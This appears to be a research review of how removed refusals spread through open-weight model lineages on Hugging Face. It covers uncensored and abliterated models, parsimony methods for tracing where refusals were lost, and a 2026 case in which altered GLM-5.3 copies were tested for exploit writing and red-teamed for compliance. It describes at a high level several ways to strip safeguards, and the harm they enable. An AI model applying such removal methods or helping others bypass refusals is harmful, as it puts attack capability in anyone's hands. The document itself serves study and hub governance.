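Biologists have had similar trouble with guilt by association. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) predicted gene function well without using any information about which genes interact, because a gene with many known functions is a safe guess for almost any function. In *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (2012), they used a network of just 23 links to match the performance of a mouse gene network with 4.5 million.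 They concluded that good cross-validation scores do not show that such a network can predict unknown functions.

A model's relatives provide limited evidence even about its simpler traits. Horwitz and colleagues filled in missing licences and other details by majority vote among models that share a parent. Ajibode and colleagues got better results from a model's own tags and configuration file than from its relatives, and found that methods based on relatives produced no result for 7.5% to 16.6% of models. Neither study tried to predict refusals.

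### Testing the finds

Lin and colleagues also gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 106 models. The 84 that UFinder had classed as uncensored answered 69.29% of the prompts on average, compared with 23.12% for the 22 it had classed as safe. Two AI judges rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5, and both gave the uncensored models an average above 4 and the safe ones below 2.

The researchers counted a response as an answer unless it contained one of 227 refusal phrases. They took these phrases from scripts people use to delete refusals from training data. A model trained on data filtered this way might avoid the phrases but still decline in other words. The harmfulness ratings make it unlikely that this explains much of the gap.

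Lin and colleagues report that all 84 models were uncensored, but they don't give the cut-off they used. The sample is also less informative than it seems, because only 48 of the 84 were chosen at random, 12 for each of the four ways of making a model. The other 36 and all 22 safe models were tested because they were parents of those 48. Only 12 of the randomly chosen models were compressed, although compressed models make up three quarters of the finds. Even if 22% of the compressed models were wrongly classified, there would be about a 5% chance that all 12 picked were correct.

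The test gives almost no information about recall. To estimate how many uncensored models UFinder missed, the researchers would have had to test a random sample of the 5,506 models it classed as safe.

### Training data as a second route

Safety removal can also spread through shared training data, even between models with no common ancestor. Lin and colleagues found 637 uncensored models whose records listed their training data. These models used 719 datasets, with an average of 5.15 models per dataset, and 87 used the most popular one. UFinder classed 398 of the graph's datasets as toxic and 161 as stripped of refusals. The datasets have lineages too, since at least 53 of those stripped of refusals were combinations of earlier datasets, and uncensored models generated at least 11 of the toxic ones. One altered model can therefore influence another without passing on any weights, as a teacher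 model does in distillation.

A shared dataset is weak evidence of a shared cause, though. Each model apparently used almost six datasets on average, and one listed 47, so any one of them may have had little effect on refusals. The label "toxic" can also mislead. In samples of 500 responses from each of ten datasets, the researchers found an average of 96.5 refusals in the two classed as toxic, an average of 58 in the seven ordinary ones, and none in the one classed as stripped of refusals. To find out whether a dataset weakens refusals, someone would have to train a refusing model on it and test the result, as Cao and colleagues did with harmless data.

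Only 5% of the uncensored models listed any training data, so this route is probably more common than the records show.

### Newer counts and links to real services

No later study seems to have repeated the graph classification. The closest is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) by the security company 10a Labs, which collected 17,727 candidates through search terms and by going through the uploads of prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted them into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets, and rejected the rest as false matches. Excluding the datasets, compressed copies make up two thirds of the models, close to the three quarters in the earlier study. But nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, so their precision and recall are unknown.

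Original uncensored models and compressed copies mostly came from different uploaders. 10a Labs found that 61% of the accounts that published originals had published only one, while three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies.

Both studies also looked for software that uses these models. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services, most of them for erotic role-play or unrestricted chat, and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 229 open-source applications on GitHub and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for NSFW role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, a category that included hacking, fraud and malware. The two shares cover different kinds of use, so they don't show that malicious use became more common. A service that uses an uncensored model also doesn't necessarily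 depend on safety removal, because some uncensored models never refused requests in the first place.

### Why inferred labels can't prove inheritance

Using UFinder's results to test whether the loss of refusals passes from parent models to their children would be circular. Suppose B has ten unlabeled children. Six answer harmful requests, and four refuse because their makers trained them to refuse again. If a program classes all ten as uncensored because B is, comparing the labels will show that 100% of the children match B, although only 60% do. The comparison would give 100% whatever the true figure was.

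Behavioural tests can avoid this circularity because they measure parents and children separately. Lin and colleagues partly did this when they tested their 48 randomly chosen models and those models' parents.

| How the model was made | Harmful prompts answered by parents | Harmful prompts answered by children |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct edit | 12.5% | 68.0% |
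| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The table suggests that fine-tuning and direct edits removed refusals, while most merges and compressed copies inherited the loss. In one case, a merge answered 58.2% of the prompts, while its parents answered 85.5% and 47.3%.

However, the researchers drew all 48 children from the models that UFinder classed as uncensored. Any merges of altered models that refuse, and that UFinder correctly classed as safe, would have been excluded. The table is good evidence that the loss can be inherited, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To measure that, a researcher would first test the parents, then choose children at random from both altered and refusing parents and test them regardless of their labels. Children that UFinder had classed differently from their parents would be especially useful, because they would show whether it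 can recognize an exception.

Newer studies have measured behaviour directly instead of inferring it from related models, but they don't settle the question either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal varied less between generations of Llama or Qwen models than between the two families. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison covered the developers' own releases, which can share safety training without sharing weights. Among published derivatives, Han and Takahashi's safety scores varied so much between children of the same parent that no program could have predicted them from the parent alone.

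## Finding the point in a lineage where refusals were lost

Refusals disappear from a lineage wherever a model that refuses harmful requests is the direct parent of one that answers them. No published study appears to have mapped these points across a hub. But in March 2026 Cebrian traced another trait, the ability to work with images, through the model families on the Hub, and much of that method would also work for refusals.

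### How the ability to work with images spread

Cebrian used records collected by Laufer and colleagues, which cover 1.86 million models and 3.02 million relations between them. Cebrian judged what a model could do by its task tag, and counted it as an image model if the tag was for turning images, or images and text together, into text. The table shows how often a parent tagged for text generation had a child tagged as an image model.

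| Relation | Arrows from text models | Arrows to image models | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 22,928 | 50 | 0.218% | 0.165–0.287% |
| Merge | 11,594 | 12 | 0.104% | 0.059–0.181% |
| Quantized copy | 10,487 | 14 | 0.133% | 0.080–0.224% |
| Adapter | 97 | 1 | 1.031% | 0.182–5.611% |

These rates are very low and did not rise steadily. The rate for fine-tunes peaked at 0.943% in November 2024, when 10 of 1,061 arrows led to an image model, and later fell back to nearly zero.

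Image models, by contrast, often had children that were also image models. Of 1,526 fine-tuning arrows that started at an image model, 1,005 (65.9%) led to another one. Of the fine-tuning arrows that led to an image model, 94.5% also started at one, and only 4.7% started at a text model. The 65.9% measures how often a child keeps the trait, and the 94.5% measures how often a child with the trait could have inherited it.

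About 60% of image models had no recorded parent. Cebrian concludes that the ability usually entered a family through a rare new model and then spread among its descendants. The evidence that it spread to descendants is stronger than the evidence that it began in new models because, as Cebrian acknowledges, a model without a recorded parent may still have one.

Rounding a model's weights can't teach it to read images, so the 14 apparent gains among quantized copies are almost certainly errors in the records, such as a parent with the wrong tag. The rate of apparent gains among quantized copies is more than half the rate among fine-tunes, so many of the 50 gains recorded for fine-tunes may be errors too.

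### A few parents with many children

In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Cebrian found a similar pattern among image models. Donut, a document-reading model, was the parent in 28.2% of the parent-to-child fine-tuning links between image models, and the top three parents together accounted for 48.9%.

Cebrian also calculated an effective number of parents, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each parent's share of the children. If one parent has half the children and two others have a quarter each, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or 2.7. A few parents dominated at first, and the effective number later rose as people began to fine-tune a wider range of image models.

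The shares need checking before anyone reuses them. The study lists one parent's 127 arrows as 8.59% of the total, which implies about 1,478 arrows between image models, not 1,005. If both 1,478 and the total of 1,526 arrows from image models are right, 97% of the children kept the ability, not 66%.

Cebrian's ranking counts only direct children, and it includes parents that may have inherited the ability. A study of refusals should instead start from each model that lost its refusals and count all the altered descendants that inherited the loss. Download figures can't replace this count, because the concentration found in the 2025 census could come from repackaging.

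### Applying the method to refusals

A study of refusals would replace the task tag with a behavioural test and calculate two rates for each type of relation. The rate of loss is the share of refusing models' children that are altered, and the rate of inheritance is the same share for altered models' children. Quantized copies could again serve as a check, because rounding a model's weights should rarely end its refusals. If many quantized copies of refusing models appeared altered, the tests or the declared parents would probably be wrong.

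Existing comparisons of parent and child models are too narrow to give these rates for a hub. Han and Takahashi tested only a few hand-picked models, and Cao and colleagues tested only fine-tunes they had made themselves.

The closest study of a whole hub is about unsafe files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started with 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code, and traced their relatives through declared parents. Of 419 fine-tuned children of flagged models, 43 (10.3%) were also flagged. Of 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent, only 57 (1.5%) had a flagged parent. The counts of 43 and 57 probably cover different sets of relations, since they would otherwise match.

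Most flagged models had no flagged parent on record, whereas most fine-tuned image models had a parent with the same ability. One likely reason is that many of the threats depend on the file format, and whoever makes a child model can save it in a safer format. Refusals depend on the weights, so inheritance is more likely, but only tests can show how common it is.

### One loss or four

Biologists often reconstruct a trait's history using parsimony, which means choosing the history with the fewest changes. Suppose an intact model, I, has three fine-tunes, A, B and C. B1 and B2 are quantized copies of B, and M is a merge of B and C. Tests show that A and C still refuse harmful requests, but B, B1, B2 and M do not.

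| Model | State | True parent | New loss? | Declared parent | Apparent new loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | I | No | I | No |
| B | Altered | I | Yes | I | Yes |
| C | Refuses | I | No | I | No |
| B1 | Altered | B | No | I | Yes |
| B2 | Altered | B | No | I | Yes |
| M | Altered | B and C | No | I | Yes |

When the true parents are recorded, a single loss of refusals between I and B explains all four altered models. If every uploader names I as the parent instead, the four models appear to have lost their refusals separately. Uploaders could easily name I because they copied its model card or wanted to credit the original developer.

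The wrong records also distort the rates. If we leave out the merge, model I has three children, one of them altered, so the rate of loss is 1 in 3. In the records, it has six children, four of them altered, so the rate appears to be 2 in 3. The true lineage also has two arrows from B to its quantized copies, both of which inherited the loss. The records contain no arrows from an altered parent, so the loss seems never to have been inherited.

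M complicates the count even when the records are right, because it is altered and one of its parents, C, is not. *On Computing the Maximum Parsimony Score of a Phylogenetic Network* (Fischer, van Iersel and colleagues, 2013) compares two ways to handle a descendant with two parents. The "hardwired" count includes every arrow, so it finds two changes, one from I to B and one from C to M. The "softwired" count keeps only one parent for each merged descendant, chosen to give the fewest changes. Here it keeps B as M's parent and finds one change, because keeping C would give two.

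The softwired count makes more sense for refusals, since M could have inherited the loss from B. But it can hide a new loss. *On the Quirks of Maximum Parsimony and Likelihood on Phylogenetic Networks* (2015) notes that adding a connection to a network never increases the softwired count. If a merge's record wrongly lists an altered model as a second parent, a loss that happened during or after merging can look inherited.

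### Testing ancestors instead of inferring them

Biologists need parsimony because they usually can't observe the ancestors. In research on how cells develop, *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context* (2026) calls this the central challenge of reconstructing ancestral states, because nobody has measured any of the ancestors and so there are no true answers to learn from. But if B is still on the Hub, a researcher can test it instead of inferring its state from B1 and B2.

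A binary search can find where refusals were lost without testing every ancestor. Suppose a line of descent has 40 steps, with a refusing root at one end and an altered model at the other. The researcher tests the model in the middle, then continues in the later half if it refuses or the earlier half if it is altered. Repeating this finds a refusing parent with an altered child in at most six tests, whereas testing every model between the two ends would take 39. If someone restored the refusals along the way and another person removed them again, the search might find the earlier loss instead of the one that matters for the final model.

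Parsimony is still useful when an ancestor is no longer available. Suppose B's uploader deletes it, but the records of B1, B2 and M still list it. If B was altered, a single change accounts for the lost refusals across the family. If B refused, there must have been three changes, because B1, B2 and M each lost their refusals separately. Parsimony favors the history in which B was altered, which is correct in this example.

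If B1 is the only descendant left, the method can't show whether the refusals disappeared between I and B or between B and B1. If B is also missing from the records, B1 may look like a direct child of I.

### Estimating a rate of loss

Once researchers know which arrows lost refusals, they can estimate how often it happens. Suppose they test 200 fine-tunes of refusing parents and find that six are altered. The estimated rate of loss is 3%, but another 200 fine-tunes might easily include three altered models or ten. Cebrian expressed this uncertainty with a Wilson interval, which also works for small proportions:

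interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of arrows, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, this gives (0.0396 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0192, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. The interval extends further above 3% than below it, because a rate can't be less than zero. If none of the 200 fine-tunes were altered, the interval would run from 0% to 1.9%, so that result would not show that losses never happen.

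The formula assumes that the arrows are independent. If one person made all six altered models with the same program, they are closer to one event than to six, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Researchers could reduce this problem by grouping models by uploader or family and checking how much the result changes when they leave one group out.

A single rate for all fine-tunes could also mislead. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning could preserve, weaken or improve safety, depending on the training method and the original model. Of the four model families it compared, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with adapters, refusals weakened in 10 of 15 fine-tunes of OLMo 2 13B but in only 4 of 15 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 12B.

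The rate also depends on how a loss is defined. By Cao and colleagues' 10-point threshold, 84 of their 138 fine-tunes had weakened refusals. If a model instead had to answer at least half of the harmful requests to count as altered, their results imply that at most 33 would qualify.

Refusals can also fade over several generations. If a root model answers 1% of harmful requests and each of three successive fine-tunes adds 8 points, the last model answers 25%, although no step crossed the 10-point threshold. This is plausible, since nine of Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes on general or programming instructions added between 2 and 10 points without counting as weakened. Comparing the last model with the root would reveal the loss, but no single step accounts for it.

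### When someone restores the refusals

Traits that never change back are easier to reconstruct. *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) explains that if changes are rare and permanent, an ancestor most likely had a new feature only if all its descendants have it. If the loss of refusals followed this pattern, one refusing descendant would be enough to show that a missing ancestor also refused.

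But people can restore refusals, as Hurtado did by retraining an abliterated model. Han and Takahashi developed a method that needs no retraining. They calculate a small adapter from an official chat model and add it to other people's fine-tunes of the same model. On average, the adapter raised the safety scores of the small Llama models they tested by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points these models had lost. The size of the gain is uncertain because their scoring was unreliable. Calculating one version of the adapter took only a minute or two, and the same adapter works on many fine-tunes, so restoration could become common.

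In the example, suppose someone trains B to refuse again and publishes the result as D, and B's uploader then deletes B. A researcher who assumes that losses are permanent would see that D refuses and conclude that B did too. B1, B2 and M would then seem to have lost their refusals separately. A researcher who allows for restoration can explain the same results with two changes instead of three, a loss in B and a restoration in D.

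Parsimony can still give the wrong history if fewer models survive. With only B1 and D left, the true history has two changes, but a false history in which B refused and B1 lost its refusals has only one. Testing a surviving copy of B would show whether it refused.

### Whether a merge passes on the loss

In the example, M was altered, but a merge with one altered parent can also keep its refusals. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) reported that several popular merging methods pass on unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. Other experiments show that the result depends on the method and on how much each parent has changed.

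Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 chat model on conversations between doctors and patients. The share of harmful instructions it answered in one test rose from 1.2% to 38.9%. When they merged it with the original model by taking a weighted average of the two, the share fell to 4.1%. When they used SLERP, which moves between the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, it fell only to 24.3%. Two merges of the same parents could therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold for deciding whether a model has lost its refusals.

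Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tunes of a small Gemma chat model. The one trained to rate how harmful medical requests were refused only 0.8% of a set of adversarial prompts, while the one trained to refuse such prompts refused 88.0%. Four merging methods, all giving the two models equal weight, produced models that refused 81.1% to 85.3%.

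The refusing parent had trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other parent, and its weights had changed four to five times as much. The researchers then retrained it on the same number of examples as the other parent. The retrained version refused 77.0% of the prompts, and its merges refused between 29.2% and 69.2%. The parent with the larger change seems to have more influence, though the retrained parent also refused less often before merging. If the same is true of deliberately altered models, which neither experiment tested, a heavily retrained one could dominate a merge, while a small edit might have less effect.

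Merges therefore need their own rates, one for merges whose parents are all altered and another for merges with both altered and refusing parents. A combined rate would depend on which kind of merge was more common.

### Popular families get more attention

Hurtado notes that uncensored or abliterated versions appear within days of major releases. Researchers also tend to study the best-known families, so a family may seem to lose refusals often because more people are looking. If 3% of fine-tunes are altered in each of two families, a researcher who tests 500 models from the first and 50 from the second should expect to find about 15 losses in the first and one or two in the second. Dividing by the number of models tested corrects for this, but only if those models are representative of their family. Rarely downloaded models are also less likely to have a declared parent, so they may never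 be counted.

Choosing which models to test by their labels causes a larger error. Suppose a popular model has 1,000 fine-tunes, of which 40 have the label "uncensored". A researcher tests 20 of the labelled models and finds 18 altered, then tests 160 of the others and finds two. The raw rate of 20 in 180, or 11.1%, is too high because the researcher tested half of the labelled models but only a sixth of the rest. Scaling up each group separately gives 36 altered models with the label and 12 without, or 4.8% of all the fine-tunes.

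Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unlabelled models. Two losses in 160 tests give a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 4.4%, so the family could have about 3 to 43 altered fine-tunes without a label. The researcher would have to test more unlabelled models to narrow that range.

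## GLM-5.3 in 2026: altered copies and a removal from the hub

Hubs have to decide what to do about altered models without waiting for researchers to estimate how common they are. Hugging Face faced this decision after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a language model that is unusually good at attacking software. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026. By the end of August, a startup was selling access to an altered version. In early October, Hugging Face removed one altered copy from the Hub but left others.

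### Altered copies within days

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company considered the model capable enough that it withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners.

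According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights. Screening and monitoring normally run as separate programs, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the GLM-5.3 weights came out around 28 August. Vonk (2026) says in *Open weights, no brakes* that modified versions were online within days. The earliest one with a firm date is a commercial version that a Palo Alto startup launched on Monday 31 August, according to Wright (2026) in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

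Other people published altered weights for anyone to download, including at least one copy whose name refers to a 4-bit format. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model has 320 billion weights, which would fill 640 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 160 gigabytes at 4 bits. Few people have a computer that can run a model this large, so size limits the use of these copies more than it does for most altered models. The same article says that Z.ai used the permissive MIT licence, but Z.ai's own Hub record for *GLM-5.3* lists a separate licence named after the model. That record is the better starting point for checking whether the altered copies kept the original licence.

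The startup's customers don't need the hardware, because they send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. This also lets the startup set limits that a downloaded model would not have. It says its model will not write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that the startup also offers audit logs and rules that customers can set. Mills adds that the startup's models have written code to steal passwords and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens in tests, but doesn't say who ran them.

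Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were turning dangerous capabilities into products without any regulation. The US government had introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks in August, but 商傳媒 notes that it did not cover open models and that no federal policy required developers to include specific safeguards.

### What Anthropic found

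Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examined how well the model could attack software and how easily people could get past its refusals. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected security teams. All the tests ran in isolated environments. Vonk gives the results:

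| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Taking full control of a program's execution, in 100 tasks based on open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner did not intend. The difference of six attempts in the first test could easily be due to chance. In the second test, GLM-5.3's predecessor and an older Claude model both scored zero.

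The researchers also tested the model on more realistic tasks. One researcher had it work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit chain in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention.

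The researchers tested GLM-5.3's refusals by asking it to attack a critical system in a simulated world, with 50 runs for each of three techniques. Two techniques changed only the text that the model received, and it complied in 64% and 92% of the runs. The third changed the model's weights, and the altered model complied in all 50 runs (Wilson interval 93% to 100%). The altered model still refused 2% to 12% of other clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before the change. It did no worse on science questions.

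The 12% is how often GLM-5.3 succeeded at a difficult task, while the 100% is how often an altered copy agreed to attempt a harmful one. Anthropic altered its own copy, so the study does not show how the versions on the Hub behave. One uploader claims that their version refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within Anthropic's range, but that figure comes from the uploader's own tests.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk points out that two of the three techniques are impossible through Anthropic's API, which doesn't give customers the necessary access. The comparison therefore reflects both the effect of keeping the weights private and the quality of the safety training. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and profits if customers prefer closed models.

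An assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives some independent support. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best American models. On the benchmark that Anthropic used for the Chrome exploits, CAISI scored it at 61.1%, compared with 100% for the best American result. CAISI's score is compatible with Anthropic's 12% because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit.

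These results suggest that counting altered models is not enough to judge how serious the problem is. One altered copy that keeps GLM-5.3's abilities could help an attacker more than hundreds of altered copies of a small model.

### One removal and what remained

The copy that Hugging Face removed in early October had a name advertising it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed that model and not others, but got no reply.

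Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Whether a model breaks this rule therefore depends on its purpose, and someone who removes a model's refusals may not intend any of these uses. If two people uploaded identical weights, one for attacks and one for research, only the first would clearly break the rule.

But the policy does not fully explain why other altered models remained in November. The same uploader still had several on the Hub, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders openly advertised their models for offensive uses, and the makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about a single model, or it may not have reviewed the others.

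Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, did not own Hugging Face when this happened. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), published on 3 September, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the Hub would continue to support open models from every developer, but the promise does not specify how it would treat altered copies of them.

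### Should a hub host altered models?

George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". He is concerned that open models have become nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and that altered copies offer those abilities to anyone, whatever their intentions.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but objects to mass distribution because it also supplies people who couldn't or wouldn't do the work. This argument is stronger for larger models. If anyone can alter a small model on a home computer, taking down a ready-made copy achieves little. Altering a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes much more computing power, so a ready-made copy saves an attacker more.

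The developer of a tool for removing refusals defended the practice to Stokel-Walker, saying that it only turns a model into "an answering machine" and that an altered model need not serve a harmful purpose. Security teams also have a practical reason to want fewer refusals. When an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's first attempt to analyse the attack, using commercial models, failed. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) uses the incident to argue that security teams should have an open model ready on their own machines. This supports open weights more than altered ones, since an unaltered open model may be enough.

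Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who traced refusal to a single direction in 2024, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models.

There is little evidence of actual harm from GLM-5.3. According to Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert sees this as a reason not to ban open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

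### Finding copies of a removed model

Once a hub has decided to remove an altered model, a lineage record could help it find the copies. Suppose B is an altered version of R, and the hub removes B. Five related models remain:

| Model | Evidence that could link it to B | What the hub would still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| B's files, uploaded again under a new name | Identical file hashes | Whether the new description changes its status under the policy |
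| A quantized copy that names B as its parent | The declared parent | Whether the record is correct |
| A quantized copy that names R as its parent | A comparison of weights, which may not distinguish B from R | Whether the copy refuses |
| A fine-tune of B, trained to refuse again | The declared parent or the weights | Whether the refusals are really back |
| A separate alteration of R | None, although its weights may resemble B's | Whether it breaks the policy itself |

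The hub has to save the evidence before it deletes B. It could keep the file hashes, a compressed fingerprint of the weights and the results of refusal tests, without letting anyone download the model. This would be easier for Hugging Face than for outside researchers, who would have to download the files first.

Deleting every match automatically would be a mistake, because the fourth model in the table descends from B but refuses harmful requests, and the fifth does not descend from B at all. The search can produce a list of models to review, but someone has to apply the policy to each one.

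The hub could also use the record to tell original alterations from repackaged copies. If several altered versions of GLM-5.3 come from one person's work, that person may be able to explain all of them when contacted. Neither similar weights nor upload dates are enough to show that they do.

### Passing a warning to descendants

Instead of removing B, a hub could attach a warning that B's descendants inherit automatically. To be accurate for all of them, the warning could say "An ancestor of this model had lost its refusals", since "This model has no refusals" would be false for the fine-tune that refuses again, and perhaps for a merge of B with a refusing model. The hub could also add the result of a refusal test where one exists.

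This warning would help people who unknowingly built on an altered model, but it would also give uploaders a reason to leave the parent field blank or to name R instead of B. The more a label hurts an uploader's downloads or reputation, the less a hub can rely on voluntary records to apply it. The hub would have to check declared parents against the weights, at least for popular models.

Signed parent records could solve part of this problem. They would extend Hurtado's proposal of signed hashes for original models. The maker of a derivative would use a private key to sign a statement listing the hashes of the derivative and its parent. Anyone with the matching public key could check who signed the statement and whether anyone had changed it since. Because the statement identifies files by hash, it would remain usable if someone renamed or deleted the parent's repository.

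A record with a valid signature could still be false, because the person who quantized B could sign one that names R instead. A hub could prevent this by doing the conversion itself, since it would know the input and output files and could sign the record in its own name. For fine-tunes made elsewhere, it would still have to compare weights. The Hub's existing parent field provides no such check.

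### Copies beyond the hub's reach

Signatures and complete lineage graphs cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who saved the altered GLM-5.3 before October can still run, change or share it privately. The original weights are also public, so someone else can make another altered copy. If they never upload it, the Hub will have no record of that copy to connect to the model family.

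The record also covers hosted services only partly. The startup named GLM-5.3 as its base model, but another company could choose not to disclose this. Even if researchers recognized the model family from its outputs, they might not be able to tell whether the company had removed the refusals itself or downloaded someone else's altered copy. Removing that copy from the Hub would not interrupt the service.
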